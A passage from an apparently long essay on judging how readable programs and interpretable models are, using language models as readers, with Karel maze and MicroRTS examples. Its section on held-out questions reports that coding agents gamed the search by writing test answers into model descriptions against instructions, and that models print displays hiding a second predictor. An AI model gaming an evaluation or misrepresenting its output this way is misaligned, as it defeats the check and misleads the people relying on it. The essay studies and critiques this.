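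The numbers in this example are inconsistent, though. The paper says that the model predicts 8.50 at x₀ = 2.18, but the printed equation gives 6.51 there. It reaches 8.50 at x₀ = (8.50 − 0.01)/2.98, or about 2.85. If the expected answer was 2.18, a language model that did the algebra correctly would fail. The illustration may combine numbers from different tests. Across all the fitted models, readers passed this inverse question 25% of the time, but they passed three similar held-out questions about linear data 64% of the time, so the difficulty of working backwards can't fully explain the low pass rate.

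The correct answers to some questions come from the fitted model, and the correct answers to others come from the formula that generated the data. When they come from the formula, a model that fits the data badly can fail even if its text is clear. This may help explain why readers passed a development question about irrelevant inputs 87% of the time but passed the held-out questions about the one input with no effect only 7% of the time.

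### Scores and readers

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a weighted sum, scored 0.69 on the held-out questions with GPT-4o as the reader. A decision tree with eight end points scored 0.66. TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, scored 0.17. One would expect this order, since the first two fit into a few lines of text and the third is too large for any short text to contain.

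TabPFN's 0.17 still means that GPT-4o answered about 27 of 157 questions correctly, but many of those answers were probably guesses. When Singh and colleagues gave the questions about 41 models to GPT-5.4, TabPFN's score fell to about 0. The score for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, fell from 0.53 to 0.15. They found that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o tried anyway and was sometimes right by luck.

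The ranking of the models changed less than their scores. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4o's, and those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored more leniently, had a correlation of 0.85. A score of 0.5 therefore means little without knowing which model did the reading. In the round-trip tests of Allamanis and colleagues, stronger models gave higher scores to the same code, but here the newer GPT-5.4 gave lower scores to most of the models because it guessed less.

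### Three questions about the maze program

Nobody appears to have published a question test for policy programs, but it would be easy to adapt this one. The state takes the place of the row of inputs, and the action takes the place of the predicted number. Here again is the maze program from the first section:

```
1  while there is no marker here:
2      if the cell to the right is free:
3          turn right
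4      otherwise:
5          while the cell in front is blocked:
6              turn left
7      step forward
```

A test could include questions like these:

- **A state:** The robot faces north at the start of line 1, and its cell has no marker. There are walls to the north and east, and the other two sides are open. What does it do up to and including its next step? *It turns left once and steps west.* The cell to its right is blocked, so it goes to line 5. The cell in front is blocked too, so it turns left, finds the way clear and steps forward.
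- **A changed state:** What if there is also a wall to the west? *It turns left twice and steps south.* After the first turn it faces the new wall, so the inner loop runs again.
- **A loop:** The robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three room, facing north. There are walls all round the room and none inside it, and the only marker is in the centre. Does the outer loop ever end? *No.* The robot turns right and walks along the bottom wall, then follows the other walls back to its starting corner. It goes round the eight outer cells forever without entering the centre.

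In the terms of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the first question tests forward simulation, in which the reader predicts an output from an input. The second tests counterfactual simulation if the reader has already seen the answer to the first, because the reader must then work out how the change affects a known result.

A simulator can compute all the answers, including the one about the endless loop. Whenever the robot is at line 1, its cell and direction determine everything it will do next, because the program never moves a marker. The room's nine cells and the four directions make 36 combinations. If the robot reaches line 1 for the 37th time without having found the marker, it must have repeated a combination, so it will never stop.

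MicroRTS questions would need more care. A question could list the units, their positions and the player's resources, and ask what order a particular Worker will receive. This would test whether the reader understands which instructions take priority. The reader would also need the language description that GPT-4 received in the LINT experiments.

### Right answers without reading

A reader could answer the first two of the three maze questions without seeing the program. Almost any sensible robot would turn left and walk through the opening, and would turn back at the dead end because there is no other way out. Only the third question tests whether someone has read the program, because it can't be answered correctly by assuming that a maze robot will find its marker.

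This problem is serious in related tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, which label things such as a person's profession or an emotion. Their study repeats and extends *ConSim* (2025), which measures an explanation by how accurately a person or language model can predict a classifier's outputs after seeing the explanation. The classifier was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, so a language model that ignored it and always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

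On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes. If a model predicts all of the classifier's correct outputs, a score of 0.7 means it also predicts 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). So the language models apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations of the classifier changed few of their predictions. The explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where it was harder to answer from general knowledge.

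Hiding the class names created a different problem. When the labels were "Class_0" and "Class_1", the best explanations simply linked each label to its class name, such as "surgeon". They revealed what the labels meant without describing how the classifier worked.

The obvious precaution is to ask every question again without the program and subtract that score from the score with it, much like the forward lift of Allamanis and colleagues. Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the items that the classifier gets wrong, because they show what is peculiar to it. For a policy, that means choosing states in which it acts differently from other policies for the same task. Randomly chosen states would be a poor test in MicroRTS, where even randomly paired policies usually choose the same action, so a reader who had studied the wrong policy could do well.

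### Stopwatches and human readers

Researchers can also estimate simulatability without any reader. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate how hard it is to work out a single action, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy. A large decision tree takes up many bytes but still chooses actions quickly, because each choice follows only one path through the tree.

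Before a policy is measured, it is "unfolded", or rewritten in plain Python as a sequence of simple operations. One unfolded policy, which controls a car in a valley, calculates a weighted sum of the car's position and velocity for each of three actions and chooses the action with the largest sum. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the sums are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it chooses the third action. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even if one was much larger than another, because library code hid the difference.

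Kohler and colleagues created about 40,000 policies by training simple models to imitate neural networks. Judged by time, decision trees were more interpretable than neural networks, which agrees with earlier studies in which people judged classifiers. Judged by size, a small network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. The researchers take this as support for both measures, but the support is indirect because no person read any of the policies. A computer multiplies a velocity by 30.830 about as quickly as it compares two numbers, but most people could compare the numbers at a glance and would need pen and paper to multiply.

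The method also works poorly for loops whose length depends on the state, the feature that makes Karel programs interesting. With such a loop, the unfolded program changes from one step to the next and has no fixed size. The inner loop of the maze program, for example, runs zero, one or two times, or forever if there are walls on all four sides. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that handling such policies would need further work. They decided against language models because querying them is too slow for experiments on this scale. For a few dozen programs with loops, a question test would be better.

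In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) later ran a version of the question test with people. They trained a neural network to play Ms. Pac-Man and fitted a decision tree that imitated it. They then showed 50 people the tree, asked them to work out its action in four game states, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. They credit the procedure to Kohler and colleagues, although that earlier study had no participants.

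The study provides less evidence than its design suggests. The paper shows the participants' answers in charts but doesn't state how many were correct. The questions also don't seem to fit the tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the printed tree first checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Unless missing features count as 0, nobody could have got past the first branch. The questions may have been written for an earlier version of the tree. Even with the right tree, the participants would have been comparing numbers that meant nothing to them, because a neural network had produced all 16 features from the screen. Since they saw only one policy, the study also couldn't show whether people find some policies easier to predict than others.

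Qian and colleagues tested only people and Singh and colleagues tested only language models, and no published study appears to compare the two on the same questions about a policy program. The closest is probably *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), in which people and models predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed question. For example, they might see its answer to "Do all birds fly?" and predict its answer to "Do *some* birds fly?" The human part of the study used 50 questions with seven variations each. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer made both people and models more accurate. This result may not apply to policy programs, because a reader can often answer such questions from general knowledge, and an explanation in English is much easier to follow than a nested loop.

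Comparing people's and a model's answers question by question would show more than correlating their average scores. Suppose both get seven out of ten questions about a program right, so their averages are identical. They might miss the same three questions, which would make the model a good substitute for people on that program. Or they might miss six different questions between them, perhaps because people lose count in a loop and the model misjudges where the walls are.

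### Using the score as a target

Bashir and colleagues warn against having a search algorithm maximise LINT, which would be possible because the score needs no human readers. They say LINT shouldn't serve as an objective, just as BLEU shouldn't, a score that rates a machine translation by how many sequences of words it shares with human translations. A system that optimised for LINT might end up ignoring the rules for descriptions, so that the text would convey the program without explaining it. They would rather use the score to guide the design of a search algorithm. This differs only in degree, because a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring design is also optimising for the score, but more slowly.

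Singh and colleagues used their score as a target. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrite the code of a regression model. After each change, the agent measured how well the model predicted outcomes on 65 datasets and how many development questions GPT-4o could answer about it. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

The search mainly improved prediction. The researchers ranked the models by accuracy on every dataset and averaged each model's ranks on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. TabPFN had an average rank of 0.16, while ordinary least squares and the small tree had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. One of the new models, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and scored 0.71 on the held-out questions. It predicted almost as well as TabPFN and seemed as readable as ordinary least squares. Of the ten models the researchers selected, the one with the highest score,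 0.80, had a rank of 0.36.

They then gave these ten models to four AI data analysts as a software package. The analysts worked on 13 datasets from BLADE, a set of research questions for which experts had already written analyses. GPT-4o compared each new analysis with the experts' version and rated its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10.

| AI analyst | Mean rating with standard tools | Mean rating with the new models | Gain |
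|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The researchers also recommended two existing packages to the analysts, using the same wording as for the new models. This hardly changed the two Copilot analysts' ratings and improved Codex's by less than 3%, so a recommendation doesn't by itself explain the gains. But the experiment can't show that readability caused them, because the new models also predict better than other readable ones and print their results in a different form. The paper gives one example in which the form helped. On mortgage application data, HingeEBM's list of weights revealed a small effect of gender, and all four analysts got higher ratings with the new models than with standard tools.

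Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both judged the analyses and answered the questions that guided most of the searches. If it is biased toward a certain way of presenting results, the searches may have found models that print their results that way, and analyses that repeat this output could get higher ratings. Singh and colleagues note that the experts' analyses made the judging easier. Having people rate even a few of the analyses would show how much of the gain depends on GPT-4o's biases.

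### What held-out questions can catch

In some runs, the agents cheated by writing models that printed the answers to development questions in their own descriptions, although Singh and colleagues had told them not to write answers to the test questions into their models. Codex did this most at its highest effort setting. The researchers noticed because these models scored well on the development questions and much worse on the held-out ones.

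They report that most of the models generalised, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores. But they calculated this after leaving out the models with much lower held-out scores, which is bound to raise the correlation because those are the models whose two scores disagree. They also seem to have used the held-out questions to help select the ten models from the 467, so those models' scores are probably a little too high. Even without that bias, the margin of error on a score of 0.71 from 157 questions is about 0.07, so HingeEBM isn't clearly more readable than ordinary least squares.

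Held-out questions are much less useful against a model whose printed text doesn't match what it does. Eight of the ten selected models have a display that the agent optimised separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, prints a single linear equation, but it can also contain a hidden second model that corrects the first one's errors. The paper includes a case where the data follow y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂), and f has a slope of 1.5 when x₂ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM prints

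y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

under the heading "Ridge Regression", which isn't the method it used. If x₀ and x₁ are 0 and x₂ is −2, the printed equation gives −3.19, while the true formula gives −0.6. According to the paper, the hidden part captures the change in slope, so the model's real prediction is presumably much closer to −0.6. Anyone who relied on the text would be badly wrong.

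HingeEBM could still score 0.71 because it adds the hidden part only when the first part leaves enough variation unexplained. For a simple artificial formula, the equation may be nearly the whole model. On the real datasets used to measure prediction, the hidden part may contribute much more to the output. The held-out questions also use artificial data, so, like the development questions, they don't test whether the printed text is enough to predict the output of a model fitted to real data. A better check would give a language model the printed text and a row from a real dataset, ask it to predict the output, and compare its answer with the fitted model's prediction.

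Policy programs are safer in this respect, because the reader sees the same code that runs. Karel's language also has no comments or variable names in which to hide the answers. A robot that turns left forever is still perfectly predictable, though, so a search would have to balance the question score against reward. The search might also favour programs that are predictable only in the kinds of maze that the questions describe.

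A simulator is a better safeguard than a fixed set of held-out questions because it can generate new mazes and correct answers for every program the search tries, so there would be no particular answers to memorise. But the search could still find programs that suit a language model better than a person, such as 60 lines of "if" statements that a model traces without a mistake but a person gives up on halfway. New mazes wouldn't expose this if a model answered all the questions, so people would have to answer some of them.

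## Whether a model reader changes what readability means

If a language model traces a program easily and a person gives up on it, the program is readable to the model and unreadable to the person, and neither result is wrong. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge this about their own score in the later preprint. Measuring how interpretable a program is requires assumptions about how much the reader knows and how long they are willing to think. With LINT, the choice of model sets both assumptions, even if nobody has checked whether the model resembles the people who will use the policy.

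### Knowledge and time

The score can overstate how clear a program is to its users if the model knows more than they do, and understate it if the model knows less. Bashir and colleagues give the example of a policy that uses linear transformations, which turn the robot's readings into weighted sums. A model may be unable to describe these accurately, so the policy would get a low score even if its users were engineers who work with such formulas every day.

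Not knowing the DSL is less of a problem, because the prompts describe it. But a description can have gaps, as the missing rule about walking into walls in FourCorners suggests.

A reader can see within seconds that the robot in the maze program is looking for a marker, but may need minutes to discover that it circles forever in an empty room. More time can also reverse the ranking of two programs. In ten seconds, someone could get the general idea of the seven-line maze program but not of a 40-line policy made of simple, separate rules. After ten minutes, the same person might predict the long policy perfectly and still get the maze program wrong. Readability also depends on the task. A MicroRTS player who only wants to know whether an opponent attacks early can skip most of the opponent's program, but someone who wants to repair the program can't.

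Specifying the reader may make readability easier to measure. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues had found in earlier research that developers agreed little about which code was readable. For *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), they surveyed ten Java developers with similar experience and found significant agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a readability score should come with a description of its reader, such as a student with a year of programming who has done the Karel tutorial.

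### Code that surprises people and models

How much people and models differ as readers is partly an empirical question. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, compared them on "atoms of confusion", which are small pieces of valid code that often mislead programmers. Each one has a cleaner counterpart that does the same thing. Here are three of the 11 kinds:

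| Confusing version | Clean version | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| `int R = 3 + V1++;` | `int R = 3 + V1; V1++;` | Whether V1 grows before or after the addition |
| `2 - 4 / 2` | `2 - (4 / 2)` | Which operation comes first |
| `12 & 3` | `0b1100 & 0b0011` | The "&" works on binary digits, so the reader has to convert the numbers |

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which researchers recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 24 programmers as they worked out the output of 72 code snippets. Abdelsalam and colleagues used the electrical signal at the front of the scalp, 400 to 800 milliseconds after a programmer's eyes landed on the critical piece of code. In ordinary reading, this signal grows when a word is plausible but unexpected. For the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they used perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it.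 A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a surprisal of 3 bits.

Perplexity was higher for the confusing versions, as expected. Among those versions, code with higher perplexity also tended to produce a stronger brain response, with a Spearman correlation of 0.47. Among the clean versions, the correlation was 0.05, which is no better than chance. Perhaps clean code is so predictable for both the model and human readers that most of the remaining variation is noise. But someone choosing among policies from the same search has to rank programs that nobody wrote to be confusing, and perplexity may only weakly match human responses to those programs.

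Abdelsalam and colleagues also tried to find confusing code automatically by looking for peaks in perplexity. This caught 46 of the 72 known atoms, but it flagged almost as many places in the clean snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115). They point out that clean code can still confuse people, and perplexity at the flagged places in clean snippets correlated with the brain response (0.31). Before this analysis, they discarded any flagged region that consisted of a name, punctuation or control flow ("if" statements and loops). They left out control flow because it usually covers too much code to locate the source of confusion. A Karel program is mostly control flow, so the method would ignore much of what makes the maze program hard.

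Surprise is also different from misunderstanding. A programmer may be surprised to find `V1++` inside a sum and still get the answer right. Many readers could miss the endless circling in the maze program, even though nothing in it is surprising. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite a more direct experiment, in which Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan showed programmers different versions of the same code. The programmers answered questions more slowly and less accurately when the version had higher perplexity.

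The evidence on names and layout is less complete. The 11 kinds of atoms include missing indentation and missing braces, but Abdelsalam and colleagues combined all the kinds in one correlation, so their result doesn't show whether poor layout affects a model as much as a person. Simões and Venson found that models' ratings fell when variables were named after vegetables, but no people rated the same versions.

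### Code from the same family

Models also seem to do better on code that resembles their own. In *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models from five families (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude and Qwen) wrote Python solutions to programming problems. The researchers kept 255 correct solutions to 60 problems, choosing ones that were fairly complex and differed in wording, then asked eight models to predict each program's output for given inputs. The models typically did best on code from their own family and second best on OpenAI's code. OpenAI's models scored 98.18% on OpenAI's code.

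Gao and colleagues conclude that models overfit to familiar styles. That may be right, but the way they chose the programs offers another explanation. They kept only programs that worked, so each family's code covers only problems that the family could solve. Qwen contributed 21 programs and OpenAI 74. A Qwen model might do well on Qwen's programs because those problems are easy for it, whatever the style. Comparing families' code for the same problems would separate the two explanations. (There is also some doubt about which problems the results cover. The all-or-nothing percentages are all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit a set of 60.)

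If familiarity does help, it matters most when a language model writes the policy. Programs from a search algorithm don't come from any model family, and an instruction to step forward ten times probably looks odd to every reader. But if a coding model wrote the policy and a model from the same family judged it, the judge could rate it as more readable than another reader would find it.

A judge of this kind might also overlook faults typical of model-written code. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared code by people and by five models on 2,735 tasks. An automated measure found similar readability overall, but the models' code had its own problems, including needless complexity, redundant comments and the use of unknown library functions. The last is a problem because a model may know a library that the person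 reviewing its code has never used.

### When every program scores near 1

If a stronger model could rebuild nearly every program, LINT scores would bunch near the top and could stop separating easy programs from hard ones. This is still an inference, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a mistake at each step, and any mistake spoils the result. It then succeeds on a seven-step program 70% of the time (0.95⁷) and on a 23-step program 31% of the time (0.95²³). About 22 attempts at each program would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

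If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.1% per step, the success rates become 99.3% and 97.7%. The programs are still in the same order, but detecting the difference now takes about 900 attempts at each program. With mistakes this rare, a few misplaced brackets could also decide the ranking.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that question tests are close to this point. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 averaged 95.4% on predicting outputs, while Qwen-3 averaged 53.0%. The programs had an average cyclomatic complexity of 5.0, compared with 4 for the maze program. For simple programs, this measure is the number of branches and loops plus one. So a 2025 model already made few mistakes on programs with slightly more branching than the maze program, at least in Python.

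Some evidence suggests that a stronger reader's scores don't bunch together. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scores spread out, and small decision trees scored higher. But where scores dropped, it was often because GPT-5.4 refused to guess. A policy program's text is the whole policy, so a strong reader would have less reason to decline, and its scores could still bunch together.

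Direct ratings may be less vulnerable, because a model can judge that code is hard for people even if the model understands it easily. Wang and Barr show a well-known short program that calculates the day of the week, with the adjustment for each month hidden in a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rated it as hard to read, although it had probably seen the program many times in training. LINT and question tests measure only whether the model itself succeeds, so they don't use this kind of judgment.

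### Making a strong model read like a person

One way to prevent bunching is to use a weaker model. Abdelsalam and colleagues repeated their analysis with five models of 1.3 to 9 billion parameters and got very similar results, so a small model can match people's surprise about as well as a large one. They note that models above a certain size match human reading of ordinary language less well, and suggest that the same might be true of code. But surprise is only one aspect of reading, and when Ouédraogo and colleagues compared direct ratings, the small models' ratings were further from people's than the large models' were.

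A weaker model may also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as misplacing Karel's brackets. A sensible way to choose a model would be to test several on programs that people have already read, pick the one that fails on the same programs that people failed on, and confirm the match on new programs. This would need human readers, though not for every new policy.

Limiting how much a model reasons might imitate a reader with little time. In Gao and colleagues' tests, telling models to reason step by step raised Claude 3.7's average from 67% to 87% and Qwen-3's from 53% to 78%, but GPT-5's only from 95.4% to 96.8%. Reasoning therefore helps some models a lot, as extra time might help a person. The tests included no people, so they can't show whether a model with a short limit on its reasoning resembles a person with one minute.

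The tests also included questions about intermediate steps, such as the value of a variable after the second pass through a loop. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 answered only 19% of these correctly, although it nearly always got the final output right. Gao and colleagues infer that models often reach the final output without following the program's steps. GPT-5's figure may exaggerate this, because Claude 3.7 answered 62% correctly with the same kind of prompt despite being much worse at predicting outputs. GPT-5 may have misunderstood what the prompt required.

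People can be right for the wrong reasons too. Abdelsalam and colleagues describe an earlier study in which programmers thought aloud as they read confusing code. Some misunderstood the code but guessed the correct result from clues such as the output of a test. A question test that asks about intermediate steps would better show how a person or a model reached an answer.

A third option is to give the model a profile of the reader. Ouédraogo and colleagues assigned roles to models, and Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o sample ratings, but neither approach worked well. Singh and colleagues expect simulations of users to become more accurate, and Sergeyuk and colleagues' result suggests that developers with similar experience are consistent enough to imitate. But telling a model to read like a beginner doesn't remove what it knows. A model that recognises wall-following would have to work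 out what someone who had never heard of it would miss.

### Whose reading counts

All these adjustments assume that the model is standing in for a person. Bashir and colleagues take this position, since they want policies that people can understand and modify. On this view, the test has failed if it gives a high score to a program that a model can follow but the program's users can't.

Singh and colleagues treat AI agents as readers in their own right. They argue that agents are doing more and more data analysis, but existing tools are designed for people and often produce charts or other output that agents may find hard to use. A score for agents doesn't have to agree with human judgment, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well theirs would. Their score avoids the problem of imitation because the model taking the test is the kind of reader the score is for.

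Even so, agents differ. Singh and colleagues ran one search with GPT-5.4 answering the questions instead of GPT-4o. That search favoured weighted sums and compact trees, whereas the earlier ones had favoured models that add up separate curves or steps for each input. One run is weak evidence, because their searches varied widely even with the same settings. Still, tools designed for one agent may suit the next less well.

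Wang and Barr want code to serve both people and models as readers. They argue that as agents write more of the code, programmers become reviewers and human review becomes the bottleneck. They also expect laws and regulations to require human audits for the foreseeable future. They think readable code helps agents too, because it tends to be compact and leaves less to distract a model that can process only a limited amount of text at once. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which models, like people, struggled with code that was hard to read.

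The needs of human and model readers can still conflict. The day-of-week program is compact and a model may have memorized it, yet every developer found it unreadable. Wang and Barr's score is fitted to human ratings, so it covers only human readers. Averaging human and model scores can hide a conflict between them. A policy that gets 0.9 from models and 0.3 from people averages 0.6, the same as one that gets 0.6 from both. When both have to read the policy, the lower score is more informative than the average.

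The right position for a given policy depends on who has to act on what they read. If an agent maintains a game-playing policy and nobody else looks at the code, a score of how readable the code is to agents may be enough. If an engineer has to approve a robot's policy before the robot runs near people, the engineer's understanding matters, even if an agent can read the program well.

Programmers still expect to read code. *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners at the software company Atlassian and elsewhere. According to Atlassian's summary, *Why Code Readability Still Matters in the Age of LLM Agents*, 81% of the 118 respondents said that readability was still crucial, mostly because it reduces the cost of long-term maintenance. Of the respondents, 39% thought that code from language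 models was more readable than code by people, and 34% thought it was about the same. These are opinions about ordinary software from people whose jobs involve reading it, and they don't show how carefully people will read code once agents write most of it.

### Reading the description instead

People could also have a model read the program and then read only the model's description of it. LINT already produces such descriptions, although participants in the user studies judged the programs rather than the descriptions. If a description is good enough, it might not matter whether people can read the code.

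Whether this works depends on what the reader needs. The preprint includes this short MicroRTS program, here in words:

```
1  for each unit u:
2      order u to train Workers (direction: right; number: five)
3      if u can gather resources:
4          order u to gather resources (number: two)
5      order u to build a Barracks (direction: towards the enemy; number: eight)
```

A model might describe the program this way: "The player trains up to five Workers, sends two of them to gather resources, and builds Barracks on the side facing the enemy." This description assumes the numbers in the code are upper limits. For someone who wants a general idea of the strategy, it is easier to read than the code and requires no knowledge of the programming language.

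But the description doesn't mention that the policy never trains a soldier or orders an attack, so the Barracks serve no purpose. A person who knows the game would probably assume the Barracks are there to produce soldiers, and would be wrong about the policy even though every statement in the description is true. Someone reading the code could notice that the instruction to train soldiers is missing, because there are only five lines to check.

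Editing the policy also requires the code. To make the player train soldiers, someone has to add an instruction, and its position matters. It would get the player's resources first if it were in a separate loop before line 1, but only what the Workers and the Barracks left over if it were in a loop after line 5. The description doesn't show this. A person could ask a model to make the change, but would then have to trust both the description and the edit.

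The reader also cannot check a description without another source of information. Reading the program would defeat the purpose of having a description. Watching matches helps, but only for the situations that arise. Another option is to run the describe-and-rebuild test on the description itself. If the reconstructor also treated the Barracks as being for soldiers, the rebuilt policy would behave differently and the low score would reveal the omission. But if it followed the description literally, the description could get a perfect score and still mislead a person.

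The original program remains useful even if few people read it. Bashir and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could describe an agent's behaviour from a neural network's weights. A language model could describe the agent from its observed behaviour, but nobody could check that description against readable code. With a policy program, an expert who doubts a description can check the relevant line.

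An experiment could measure how much people miss about a policy when they read only the description. One group would get the program, another the description and a third both, and all three would answer the same questions about what the policy does. For the maze program, the first two groups might do equally well, because GPT-4's description follows the code almost phrase by phrase. The difference would probably be larger for the ten-line MicroRTS policy that puts training Workers first, because its description doesn't make that priority clear.
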